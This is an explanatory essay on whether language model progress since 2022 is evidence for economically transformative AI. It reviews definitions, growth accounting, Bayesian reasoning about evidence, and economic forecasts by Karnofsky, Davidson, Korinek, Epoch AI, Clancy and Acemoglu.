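# Whether language model progress since 2022 is evidence for economically transformative AI

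## What transformative AI means and how evidence could bear on it

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. People working on AI policy have used the term since 2016, and growth economists have since adopted it. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal list nine "grand challenges" for their field, including economic growth.

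Interest in the subject rose sharply after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. They compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and scores have climbed fast. They have also turned models into agents, which take many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser to finish a task. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that models quickly reach the top of every existing benchmark, but that the economic effects have so far disappointed outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing.

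Few researchers deny that language models have improved, but they disagree about how far anyone can infer economic change from that improvement. Some think a transformation is near, some expect AI to add only a little to growth, and others expect very large gains that take decades to arrive.

### A term for an effect

"Transformative AI" goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The term describes AI by its effects, whereas older terms described what a machine can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, and superintelligence meant an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments well enough to set off a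 second Scientific Revolution would be transformative, even if it lacked many other human abilities. The converse matters more for the evidence since 2022. A machine with every human ability would not be transformative if nobody could afford to run it or if the law kept it out of most workplaces.

Karnofsky thought this definition left a lot to judgment and added a more detailed one, which AI could satisfy in any of three ways. It could be able to do all the work of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that later drives such a transition. It could be able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Or it could be central to a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself. The condition about jobs depends only on what AI can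 do and at what price, so AI could meet it before economic output had changed at all. Karnofsky wrote that anything fitting the detailed definition would "quite likely" fit the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other. Much of the later argument among economists is about how likely that is.

Other authors use the term differently. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* defines it by ability, as algorithms that let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and that would fully automate human labour "if implemented". A high benchmark score is fairly direct evidence for transformative AI in this sense, because the definition doesn't require implementation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, found that some authors meant change on the scale of electricity or the combustion engine,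 and proposed the term "radically transformative AI" for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Evidence that would establish their milder category could fall far short of establishing transformative AI as Karnofsky defines it.

In a later note for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, partly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He tried to clear this up by charting six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed far more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

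### How large, and how fast

Forecasters have tried to quantify this. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as gross world product, the total output of the world economy, growing by more than 30 percent a year. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had used growth of 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times today's rate, as her working definition of transformative AI.

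Output that grows at a rate g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 2 percent, about the rate at which output per person has grown in the leading economies since 1900, doubling takes 35 years. At 30 percent, it takes less than three years.

The industrial revolution itself looked nothing like this, as the growth accounts for Britain show. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, starts from a standard formula:

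growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of hours worked + growth of TFP

Here α is the share of profits in national income, and TFP, total factor productivity, is the part of growth that increases in capital and labour don't explain. Between 1800 and 1830 British output grew by 1.62 percent a year, capital by 1.59 percent and hours worked by 1.33 percent. With α at 0.4, capital and labour account for 1.43 percentage points of output growth, which leaves 0.19 for TFP. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 0.29 percent a year, the difference between the growth rates of output and hours. It did not grow between 1760 and 1780.

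These are the decades known as the industrial revolution. Crafts attributes the slow growth to the new techniques having reached only a small part of the economy; steam power added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to either productivity measure between 1760 and 1830. Labour productivity growth reached 2 percent only after 1856. Other methods give similar results. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates English productivity growth at 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. For output per person, *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) finds trend growth of 0.27 percent a year between 1707 and 1822, and 1.03 percent a year from then until 1913.

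| What grows | Rate per year | Time to double | Rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| British output per person, 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 257 years | 3% |
| British output per person, 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 68 years | 11% |
| Output per person in leading economies since 1900 | about 2% | 35 years | 22% |
| World output at its recent pace | about 3% | 23 years | 34% |
| World output, lower end of Cotra's range | 20% | 3.8 years | sixfold |
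| World output, Davidson's threshold | 30% | 2.6 years | nearly fourteenfold |

"On the scale of the industrial revolution" can refer to the total change or to its speed. Growth of 2 percent a year multiplies output per person about twentyfold in 150 years, and growth of 4 percent does the same in about 75. An AI that doubled the growth rate from 2 to 4 percent for a lifetime would therefore match the industrial revolution in total change without coming near explosive growth. Cotra's definition is based on the acceleration. Growth became many times faster during the industrial revolution, and transformative AI would have to make it about ten times faster again.

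Muehlhauser added in a footnote that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact within a few decades, only that developments in AI might by then have more or less "locked in" such an impact. He suggested that the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, though most of it had yet to occur. Under this version of the definition, transformative AI could exist for years before its impact appeared in the statistics.

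### What forecasters expected in 2021

The best-known forecasts predate ChatGPT. In 2021, Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. It defined transformative AI more loosely, as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Karnofsky drew on a survey of AI researchers, which implied about 20 percent by 2036, and on a "biological anchors" model, which estimates when it will be affordable to train an AI model as big as a human brain. A much more conservative method, based only on how long people had been trying to build such AI and with what resources, gave 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Cotra's own figures were about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. By contrast, in the survey of economists on long-run growth that Davidson consulted,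 every respondent was at least 90 percent sure that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. Davidson cautioned that the survey had not asked about explosive growth or mentioned AI as a possible cause.

### From a test score to economic growth

Several steps separate a good benchmark result from faster economic growth, and progress can stall at any of them. A model that scores well on questions about legal contracts may still fail at real contract work, which is harder because a client's documents are incomplete, the instructions change halfway and somebody has to answer for mistakes. Even a model that handles all this covers only contract review, which is a small share of all paid work. Law firms then have to adopt it, which means changing how they train staff, check work and charge for it. Finally, aggregate output rises only if the lawyers' freed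 hours go into something else that people value, or if the same service now needs fewer resources.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the steps combine. Suppose AI saves 30 percent of the time on tasks that make up 20 percent of all working hours, and half of the workplaces concerned fully adopt it. The economy then saves 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 3 percent, of its hours, and output per hour rises by about 3 percent. If this takes ten years, it adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over that decade and nothing afterward. Explosive growth would need savings many times larger that continued each year as AI took over new tasks.

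The multiplication leaves out how tasks depend on one another. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) argues that benchmarks can mislead about economic transformation because they mostly measure competence at individual tasks, not how capabilities combine and scale inside organisations. The paper recommends measuring how output grows as more identical copies of a model work together, and tracking what firms spend on AI relative to their human payroll. The result of the multiplication could be too low, because many copies working in parallel might achieve more than a single score suggests, or too high, because one task that AI cannot speed up might hold back everything around it.

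*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews work on the productivity J-curve, a pattern in which firms must first spend heavily on reorganisation and other assets that the statistics miss. The gains appear in measured productivity only later. Flat measured productivity could therefore mean that the technology has failed or that firms are still learning to use it.

AI might transform the economy sooner if it speeds up AI research. Developers could use their models to build better ones long before hospitals or law firms had reorganised around them. If that sped up research enough, models would improve much faster, and cheaper, more reliable systems might then get through the remaining steps more quickly. Davidson describes a wider feedback loop in which more ideas raise output, which pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas. He argues that before about 1880 growth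 accelerated through a similar loop, in which more output supported more people, and that this loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* notes that Davidson's later work found that explosive growth from automated AI research requires demanding conditions. Faster research would also leave some delays in place, because power stations would still have to be built and licensing rules changed.

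Davidson, though sympathetic to the idea of explosive growth, allowed for a good chance that machines would match people and growth would still stay below 30 percent. In a plain-language summary for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), he put the chance that AI drives explosive growth this century at 10 percent or more. He reached this figure, roughly, by giving a more than 30 percent chance to human-level AI arriving early enough, and a more than one-third chance to explosive growth following if it did.

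### How much an observation should count

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it was more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second. Above one, it raises the odds of the hypothesis; below one, it lowers them; at exactly one, the observation is irrelevant, however striking it may be. The rule for updating is a multiplication:

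odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an observer in 2022 gives explosive growth a 20 percent probability of beginning within twenty years, which is odds of 1 to 4. Over the next few years AI capabilities grow fast, which the observer judges three times as probable if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. Measured productivity stays flat, which the observer judges 0.8 times as probable if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. The new odds are 0.25 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is a probability of 0.6 / 1.6 = 37.5 percent.

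The ratios of 3 and 0.8 have to come from somewhere. "No explosive growth within twenty years" covers at least two quite different expectations, that the gains will be modest and that they will be large but slow. Suppose the observer gives these equal weight at the start:

| View | Probability in 2022 | Chance it gave to fast capability growth | Chance it gave to flat productivity so far | Probability afterwards |
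|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth within twenty years | 20% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 37.5% |
| Large gains, but slow | 40% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52.1% |
| Modest gains | 40% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10.4% |

Fast capability growth had a probability of 0.9 under the explosive growth view, three times its average of 0.3 under the two rival views (0.5 and 0.1). Explosive growth therefore becomes considerably more probable, but nearly all of its gain comes from the modest view. The slow view also becomes more probable and remains the most likely.

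An economist who expects modest gains could fairly object to the 0.10, because someone can expect both modest gains and fast-rising test scores if they think the scores have little to do with most of the economy. Replacing 0.10 with 0.80 lowers the observer's final probability of explosive growth from 37.5 to 21.7 percent, barely above the initial 20 percent. The productivity figure is equally disputable. If the case for explosive growth implied visible gains by now, so that flat productivity had a probability of only 0.30 instead of 0.72, the two observations would cancel out and leave the observer at 20 percent.

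Forecasts written down beforehand are useful here because people can easily claim afterwards that their theory fitted the facts all along. Cotra thought transformative AI was about as likely as not by 2050, yet she underestimated algorithmic progress, an important part of what followed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later look back at her model, algorithms improved by 200 percent a year, where she had assumed 30. A 0.90 chance of fast progress may therefore be too high even for believers in transformative AI. If that chance is 0.60 and everything else in the table is unchanged, the observer ends at about 29 percent.

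Multiplying the ratios also assumes that, within each view, one observation does not change the probability of the other. Benchmarks badly violate this assumption because scores on many of them rise together for the same reasons, such as more computing power and better training methods. Counting two benchmarks as separate pieces of evidence, with a ratio of 3 each, would give a probability of 64 percent based on what may be little more than one fact. Ability and productivity can also depend on each other. For someone who believes that new abilities quickly raise output, flat productivity is more surprising after a burst of progress than without one, so it should count for more.

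How much the evidence matters depends on which hypothesis is being tested. If the hypothesis is that AI will lock in a transformation whose effects arrive over a century, a few years of flat productivity is only weak evidence against it, since British labour productivity grew by only 0.29 percent a year in the first three decades of the nineteenth century, during the Industrial Revolution. If the hypothesis is that growth will reach 30 percent within a decade, each additional flat year is stronger evidence against it than the last. Measures of ability, including the "time horizon" (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate), concern only the first step towards growth, and good results on them fit both hypotheses about equally well. The two hypotheses differ more in their predictions about later steps, such as how quickly firms adopt AI and whether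 investment and productivity accelerate. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed indicators of this kind for detecting an approaching growth explosion.

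## The view that capability trends point to transformation

People who expect AI to transform the economy within a few decades don't claim that better test scores raise output by themselves. They expect rising ability to lead to AI that can do nearly all human work, and they use growth theory to work out what would follow. The argument has four premises:

1. AI ability has risen steadily across many kinds of task.
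2. Tasks differ in difficulty by degree, and models climb from easier to harder ones as developers add computing power and improve their methods.
3. AI that could do nearly all work would substitute for human labour.
4. An economy that can manufacture its labour grows much faster than one that cannot.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has done much of the economic modelling. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for explosive economic growth at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Davidson and Cotra estimate how soon AI could do the work needed for such growth, based on the computing power it would require. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the strongest claim. Its report *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial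 Revolution had.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the idea of a continuum of difficulty. They divide work into tasks far smaller than those in a job description. Teaching an economics course, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and understanding students' questions. They rank each task by the amount of computation a machine needs to do it. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal, although people do it without thinking. They assume that machines can do every task below some threshold of computation, and that this threshold rises exponentially, as computing power has. New occupations do not escape automation for long, because they recombine the same small tasks. A prompt engineer defines a desired output, writes an instruction, reads the result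 and decides whether to try again, all of which people did long before generative AI.

Progress in language models directly supports the claims that ability is rising and that models move on to harder tasks. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that they pass the US medical licensing and bar exams. The length of software task that agents can finish, known as their time horizon, has also doubled repeatedly. The AI Futures Project uses such trends to forecast dates. Its model originally extrapolated the time horizon to predict when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that this method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would need. They now prefer to extrapolate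 how much AI speeds up programmers. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Even if they are right, the forecast covers only AI research, which is a very small part of all human work.

AI systems still struggle to fold laundry and wash dishes. Korinek and Suh's view can allow for this because they rank tasks by how hard they are for machines, which differs from how hard they are for people. But unless someone estimates in advance how much computation a task requires, any failure can be explained away by placing the task a little higher in the ranking.

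### Why growth would speed up if machines could replace labour

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, derive the effect on growth from a standard description of the economy:

Y = F(AK, BL)

Capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L produce output Y. A and B represent technology that makes each unit of capital and labour, respectively, more productive, and doubling both AK and BL doubles output. The elasticity of substitution is important because it measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. When it is below one, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. For example, a building firm with only one driver gains little from buying a second excavator.

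Capital and labour are complements today. Firms can reinvest part of their output in more machines, but they can't produce more people, so labour is the scarce input. If a country only adds machines, each new one adds less output than the last, until replacing worn-out machines absorbs all investment and growth stops. Rich countries have kept growing because better technology has raised productivity (B) by about 2 percent a year.

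Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. In the simplest case the formula becomes

Y = AK + BL

A new machine no longer needs a worker, so it adds as much output as the one before. A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If society reinvests a share s of output, and a share d of all capital wears out each year, capital and output eventually grow at the rate sA − d. With invented values of 0.5 for A, 0.4 for s and 0.1 for d, that is 10 percent a year. Reinvesting 60 percent instead of 40 would make it 20 percent. Population does not affect this growth rate, because an economy short of labour can build more machines to do the work. Growth would continue at this pace even if technology did not improve, and if A increased, the growth rate would rise.

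Trammell and Korinek find that even if capital is an imperfect substitute for labour, growth accelerates dramatically and labour's share of income falls towards zero, as long as the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one.

Natural resources slow the process because nobody can manufacture land. When Trammell and Korinek add land to the model, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can accumulate. That share is now about 67 percent, most of it labour's, so TFP growth of 1 percent a year gives output growth of 1.5 percent. Full automation would reduce the share to land's alone, about 5 percent, and the same TFP growth would then give output growth of 20 percent. This result depends on technology continuing to improve. Korinek and Suh hold technology constant in a similar extension and find that a fixed resource eventually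 stops growth.

Automated research adds a second source of acceleration. Trammell and Korinek use a common model of how technology improves:

growth rate of technology ∝ A^(−β) × R^λ

Here A is the level of technology and R is the number of researchers. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra researchers contribute when they work in parallel. In the long run technology grows λ/β times as fast as R, and one well-known estimate puts that ratio at about one third. As long as the researchers are human, R grows only with the population, so technology grows a third as fast as the population. If machines did the research while production still needed people, R could grow with output, and technology would grow half as fast as the population.

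That is a modest gain, though a burst of progress might precede it. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly as many human researchers as the world now employs. Automating research and production together has a larger effect. It sets off the feedback loop Davidson describes, and growth keeps accelerating until something the model leaves out runs short.

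Progress in language models has not tested these claims about the economy. Even perfect exam results would not show how far firms could replace workers with a model, or how fast an economy could build power stations and robots. Economic data don't yet show such substitution. Trammell and Korinek report that capital and labour remain complements, that growth is not rising, and that any increase in capital's share of income is modest. This is some evidence against a transformation already under way. It is much weaker evidence against the view that AI will transform the economy by first automating research, because people who hold that view expect little warning in the statistics.

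### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate what happens when machines take over tasks at different speeds, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. Two of the scenarios lead to AGI, on dates taken from deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Growth of output | Wages |
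|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | about 2% a year | rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | all, within 20 years | 18% a year in the long run | rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | all, within 5 years | 18% a year, with an earlier take-off | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | many at once, with a long tail left over | eventually depends on the slow automation of the tail | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

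Labour can stop being scarce before machines can do every task. Korinek and Suh's simulations begin with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. If the capital stock did not grow, workers would become interchangeable with machines once automation reached 4.6/5.6, or 82 percent, of tasks. Investment raises that threshold, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as depending on a race between automation and capital accumulation.

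The 18 percent growth figure comes from the formula (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2. The 0.5 is what a unit of capital produces in a year, 0.04 is the rate at which people discount the future, 0.1 is the rate at which capital wears out, and the 2 reflects how strongly people prefer steady consumption. None of these numbers comes from observing AI. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 a year, growth would be 8 percent.

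In all four scenarios, the maximum complexity of the tasks machines can do rises exponentially. Whether growth is 2 percent or 18 percent depends on how many tasks lie at each level of complexity and whether complexity has an upper limit, as Korinek also stresses in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). He and Suh think there may be a limit, since the human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. Rapid progress in language models is therefore consistent with both the business-as-usual scenario and the AGI scenarios. A better test would be whether the share of the remaining work that machines take over each year is rising.

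### Epoch's verdict

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, assess how likely such growth is, using Davidson's threshold of 30 percent a year. They argue that digital workers could multiply fast enough to reach it even without better technology. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices of the time, matching that would cost about $15,000 per worker, and growth would exceed 30 percent if society saved at least a fifth of its income, roughly what Western countries have saved in the past. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain. If the true figure is ten times higher, the cost is too, and society would have to save all its income. Cheaper chips would reduce the saving required, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years.

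They then examined nine objections and rated each one "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to block explosive growth. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of the review, lists three objections as the strongest: regulation, the possibility that automation takes a century or more, and the difficulty of making AI systems do what their users intend.

To prevent transformation, regulation would have to hold worldwide for decades while training costs fell and governments competed for the benefits. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and that smugglers defeated both bans. They answer the objection that automation would be slow by citing work by Cotra and Davidson on how much more computation full automation would need than the first noticeable economic effects. The largest plausible gap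 is about ten orders of magnitude, which Erdil and Besiroglu think developers would cross in 40 years at most. If AI systems remained unreliable, people would have to keep making key decisions and could become a bottleneck. Even if each of the nine objections is unlikely to be right, the chance that at least one is right could still be high, but Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to be correlated to some extent, which lowers that chance.

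"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" concludes that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. It considers a probability below 20 percent unreasonably low and high confidence unjustified. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives roughly the same odds that automation and explosive growth will both happen. That is a stronger claim, and the two agree only if AGI this century is close to certain.

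### Clancy's objections and Besiroglu's replies

Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, and Besiroglu debated the same question in *The Great Inflection?* in spring 2023. Even assuming AI could do most or all human tasks, Clancy gave only a 10 to 20 percent chance that the economy would grow at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave 65 percent on the same assumption. He also put the chance of such AI arriving this century at about 80 percent, which implies a chance of about 52 percent (0.8 × 0.65) for both.

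Clancy mainly argued that automation is nothing new. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human "computers", and US growth stayed near 2 percent. He explained this with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which an invention requires completing every one of many tasks. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and speed those up by about 1 percent. If inventing also becomes 1 percent harder each year, the two effects cancel and growth stays constant. Growth becomes explosive only if automation is much faster or reaches every task.

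Besiroglu agreed that one or the other was probably necessary, and expected both. He argued that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required costly changes around them, whereas a general AI could take over many tasks at once. Even if AI could not do a quarter of tasks, he added, output could still rise tenfold or a hundredfold, enough for a temporary explosion in growth if it happened within decades. He also noted that the computing power used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade. Clancy observed that economic growth had not accelerated in that decade.

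Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation down. Crops take time to grow, and diseases take time to progress in a clinical trial. A robot may have to learn a trade at an apprentice's pace because there is no other source of data. Builders need permits, many professions need licences, and audiences still want human performers. He said that none of these obstacles would stop explosive growth alone, but together they might. If some sectors escaped them, their output would become cheap and they would shrink as a share of the economy. Besiroglu replied that researchers with a thousand times more cognitive effort could run many experiments in parallel, design them better and replace some with simulations. He added that the profits at stake would put pressure on regulations, but Clancy found much of this reply speculative.

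Language models since 2023 have strengthened Besiroglu's reply that AI could automate many tasks at once. A single model now writes software, reads contracts and answers medical questions, a wider range of tasks than the dockside crane took over. These models have done less to settle the dispute over clinical trials, permits and apprenticeships, where the delays don't come from a shortage of intelligence.

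Clancy also doubted that models built to explain steady growth could predict a sharp change in it. Besiroglu answered that growth had accelerated after the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that several East Asian economies had sustained double-digit rates. The East Asian cases are weaker support than they look, because those countries were catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere. They show that an economy can expand its factories and cities by 10 percent a year, but to grow that fast, the world economy would also have to invent new technology.

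## The view that the economic gains will be modest

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, has made the best-known forecast of small gains. He asks how much of today's work AI can do more cheaply within ten years and how much that would save, whereas Clancy and Besiroglu debated what would happen if AI could do nearly everything. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66 percent over the decade. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year, and the ten-year total equals nine days of growth in an economy growing at 30 percent a year.

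### Hulten's theorem

The estimate rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP that the affected tasks account for × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of GDP and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can now produce the same output with 0.2 percent fewer resources, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.2 percent. This calculation doesn't require tracing the cheaper bookkeeping through every firm that uses it, because spending on a task already reflects how much depends on it. The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes when markets work reasonably well.

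An impressive technology can have a small effect on the economy. If bookkeeping used 2 percent of the economy's resources, software that did all of it for free would save only that 2 percent.

### Acemoglu's four inputs

Acemoglu starts with the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect. He takes it from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 rated whether a language model, or software built on one, could greatly reduce the time each task takes. The tasks that could be done much faster make up about 20 percent of GDP.

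Firms will not automate a task if the system costs more than it saves. Acemoglu assumes that automation will be profitable within ten years for 23 percent of the exposed tasks, a figure taken from a study of computer vision. Multiplying this by the exposed tasks' share of GDP gives 4.6 percent of GDP, which reports of his work often give as "5 percent of tasks".

The third input is the saving on each task, which he estimates by averaging the results of two early experiments. Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* (Rinehart, 2024) reports that ChatGPT cut their time by 40 percent and raised the quality of their work by 18 percent. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support staff at a software company as it introduced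 an AI assistant, and found that staff with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems an hour. Averaging the 40 and 14 percent gives a saving of 27 percent.

That saving applies only to labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the value of the exposed tasks, and Acemoglu assumes no saving on the rest, such as offices and equipment. The full calculation is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

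GDP would rise by 1 to 1.5 percent, somewhat more than TFP, because firms invest more when productivity improves. Some articles still quote a TFP gain of 0.71 percent from the April 2024 draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) discussed.

Two experiments are weak evidence for a forecast about a whole economy, and other early studies had more mixed results. Rinehart describes a trial in which GPT-4 consistently made law students faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and unevenly. After Italy banned ChatGPT in April 2023, researchers compared more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine work, which is consistent with the tool having helped them, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code without it.

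### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that suit AI. By his definition, an easy task, such as transcribing a recording, has an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and result. In a hard task, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, the right action depends on many details of the situation, and nobody may know for some time whether it worked. Because a model has no clear measure of success to learn from in such tasks, it can only imitate what people do, so it tends to perform like an average person.

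He classifies about a quarter of the affected tasks as hard and assumes that AI saves about a quarter as much on them as on easy tasks. This lowers the estimated ten-year gain to 0.53 percent (0.55 in the draft).

The distinction between easy and hard tasks matters more for later decades. AI Frontiers notes that health care, much of which Acemoglu would call hard, accounts for about 18 percent of US GDP, while copywriters make up roughly 0.17 percent of the workforce. If AI takes over easy tasks and the displaced workers move into hard ones, the part of the economy that AI barely improves will grow.

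Progress since 2022 is ambiguous evidence on this point. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming. Under Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks, we would expect rapid gains there, even on problems people find difficult. But his easy tasks also need a simple link between action and result, which a program of many thousands of lines lacks, so success at long programming projects is evidence against his view. Passing a medical licensing exam is weaker evidence, because doctors have no answer key when they treat patients.

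AI Frontiers suggests watching wages. If copywriters' pay falls while that of nurses, teachers and tradespeople holds up, Acemoglu is right. If pay gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining can explain, AI is moving into the hard tasks, as Korinek expects. The gaps had not narrowed by May 2026. Wages are an imperfect test, though, because nurses and plumbers do physical work, which language models cannot do. A plumber's repair has a clear measure of success, which is whether the pipe still leaks. Plumbers' wages could therefore hold up even if Acemoglu's distinction were wrong.

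### Changing the inputs

The simplest way to test the forecast is to put other numbers into the same formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did so in 2024 and got a TFP gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares both sets of inputs with those from a newer model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses that model to describe three possible paths to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published the paper.

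| Forecast | Share of tasks affected | Saving on their total cost | TFP gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14% | 0.66% in ten years | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 23% | 6.8% in ten years | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% | 18% | 0.7% in six years | 0.12 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% | 27% | 3.1% in six years | 0.51 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% | 48% | 13.4% in six years | 2.10 |

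(Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so their larger figures overstate the ordinary percentage. The 48 percent corresponds to a cost reduction of about 38 percent.)

Aghion and Bunel's estimate of the gain is ten times Acemoglu's, mostly because their share of tasks affected by AI is 6.5 times his. Their saving per task is only 1.6 times his. Even if AI did all of Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6 percent over the decade. If AI affected tasks worth 50 percent of GDP and halved their cost, the gain would be 25 percent, or 2.3 percent a year. That would roughly double the current growth of output per person in the leading economies, but growth would still be far below explosive, and the boost would end once the savings were complete.

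Better models can increase the share of tasks affected by doing more kinds of work and by doing it cheaply enough for automation to be profitable. Evidence that models are becoming more capable is therefore directly relevant to that share, which is the input that matters most, but benchmark scores do not measure what fraction of GDP has become profitable to automate.

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports scenarios from Korinek and colleagues for how much AI could raise GDP by 2030. Compared with an economy without AI, GDP would be 1.6 percent larger if AI does 4 percent of tasks, 8.3 percent larger if it does 12 percent, and 32 percent larger if it does nearly a third. In this last, extreme scenario, unemployment would also reach almost 12 percent.

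The formula is unreliable for large changes because it is a first-order approximation, which treats each task's share of spending as fixed while costs fall. In the earlier example, where the cost of tasks worth half of GDP halves, the formula gives a gain of 25 percent. If the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, total cost falls from 100 to 75, and the same resources produce 100/75 times as much, or 33 percent more. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, firms shift towards the cheaper tasks and output rises by 41 percent. With a cost reduction of 90 percent, the formula gives 45 percent, while the exact gains are 82 and 216 percent respectively.

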